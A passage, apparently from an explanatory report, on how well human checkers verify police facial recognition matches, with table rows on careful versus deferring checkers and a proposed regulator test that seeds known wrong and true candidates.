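| One careful person and one who copies the first | 41 | 20 | 67 percent |
| Two careful people working independently | 36 | 4 | 90 percent |

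The checks in the last two rows would produce the same paperwork, with two signatures on every match. Two careful checkers would also do less well than the table suggests if the same look-alikes fooled both. Western Australia's two-person check, for instance, seems to have stopped none of the nine incorrect alerts.

A check by someone who always defers may be worse than no check if it makes an officer or a judge more confident, because they might believe a candidate has a 67 percent chance of being right when the true figure is 31 percent. A regulator could find out which row of the table describes a particular force by secretly adding known wrong candidates to the force's search results and counting how many the checkers reject. It would also have to add some known true matches, because otherwise a checker who rejected everyone would get a perfect score.
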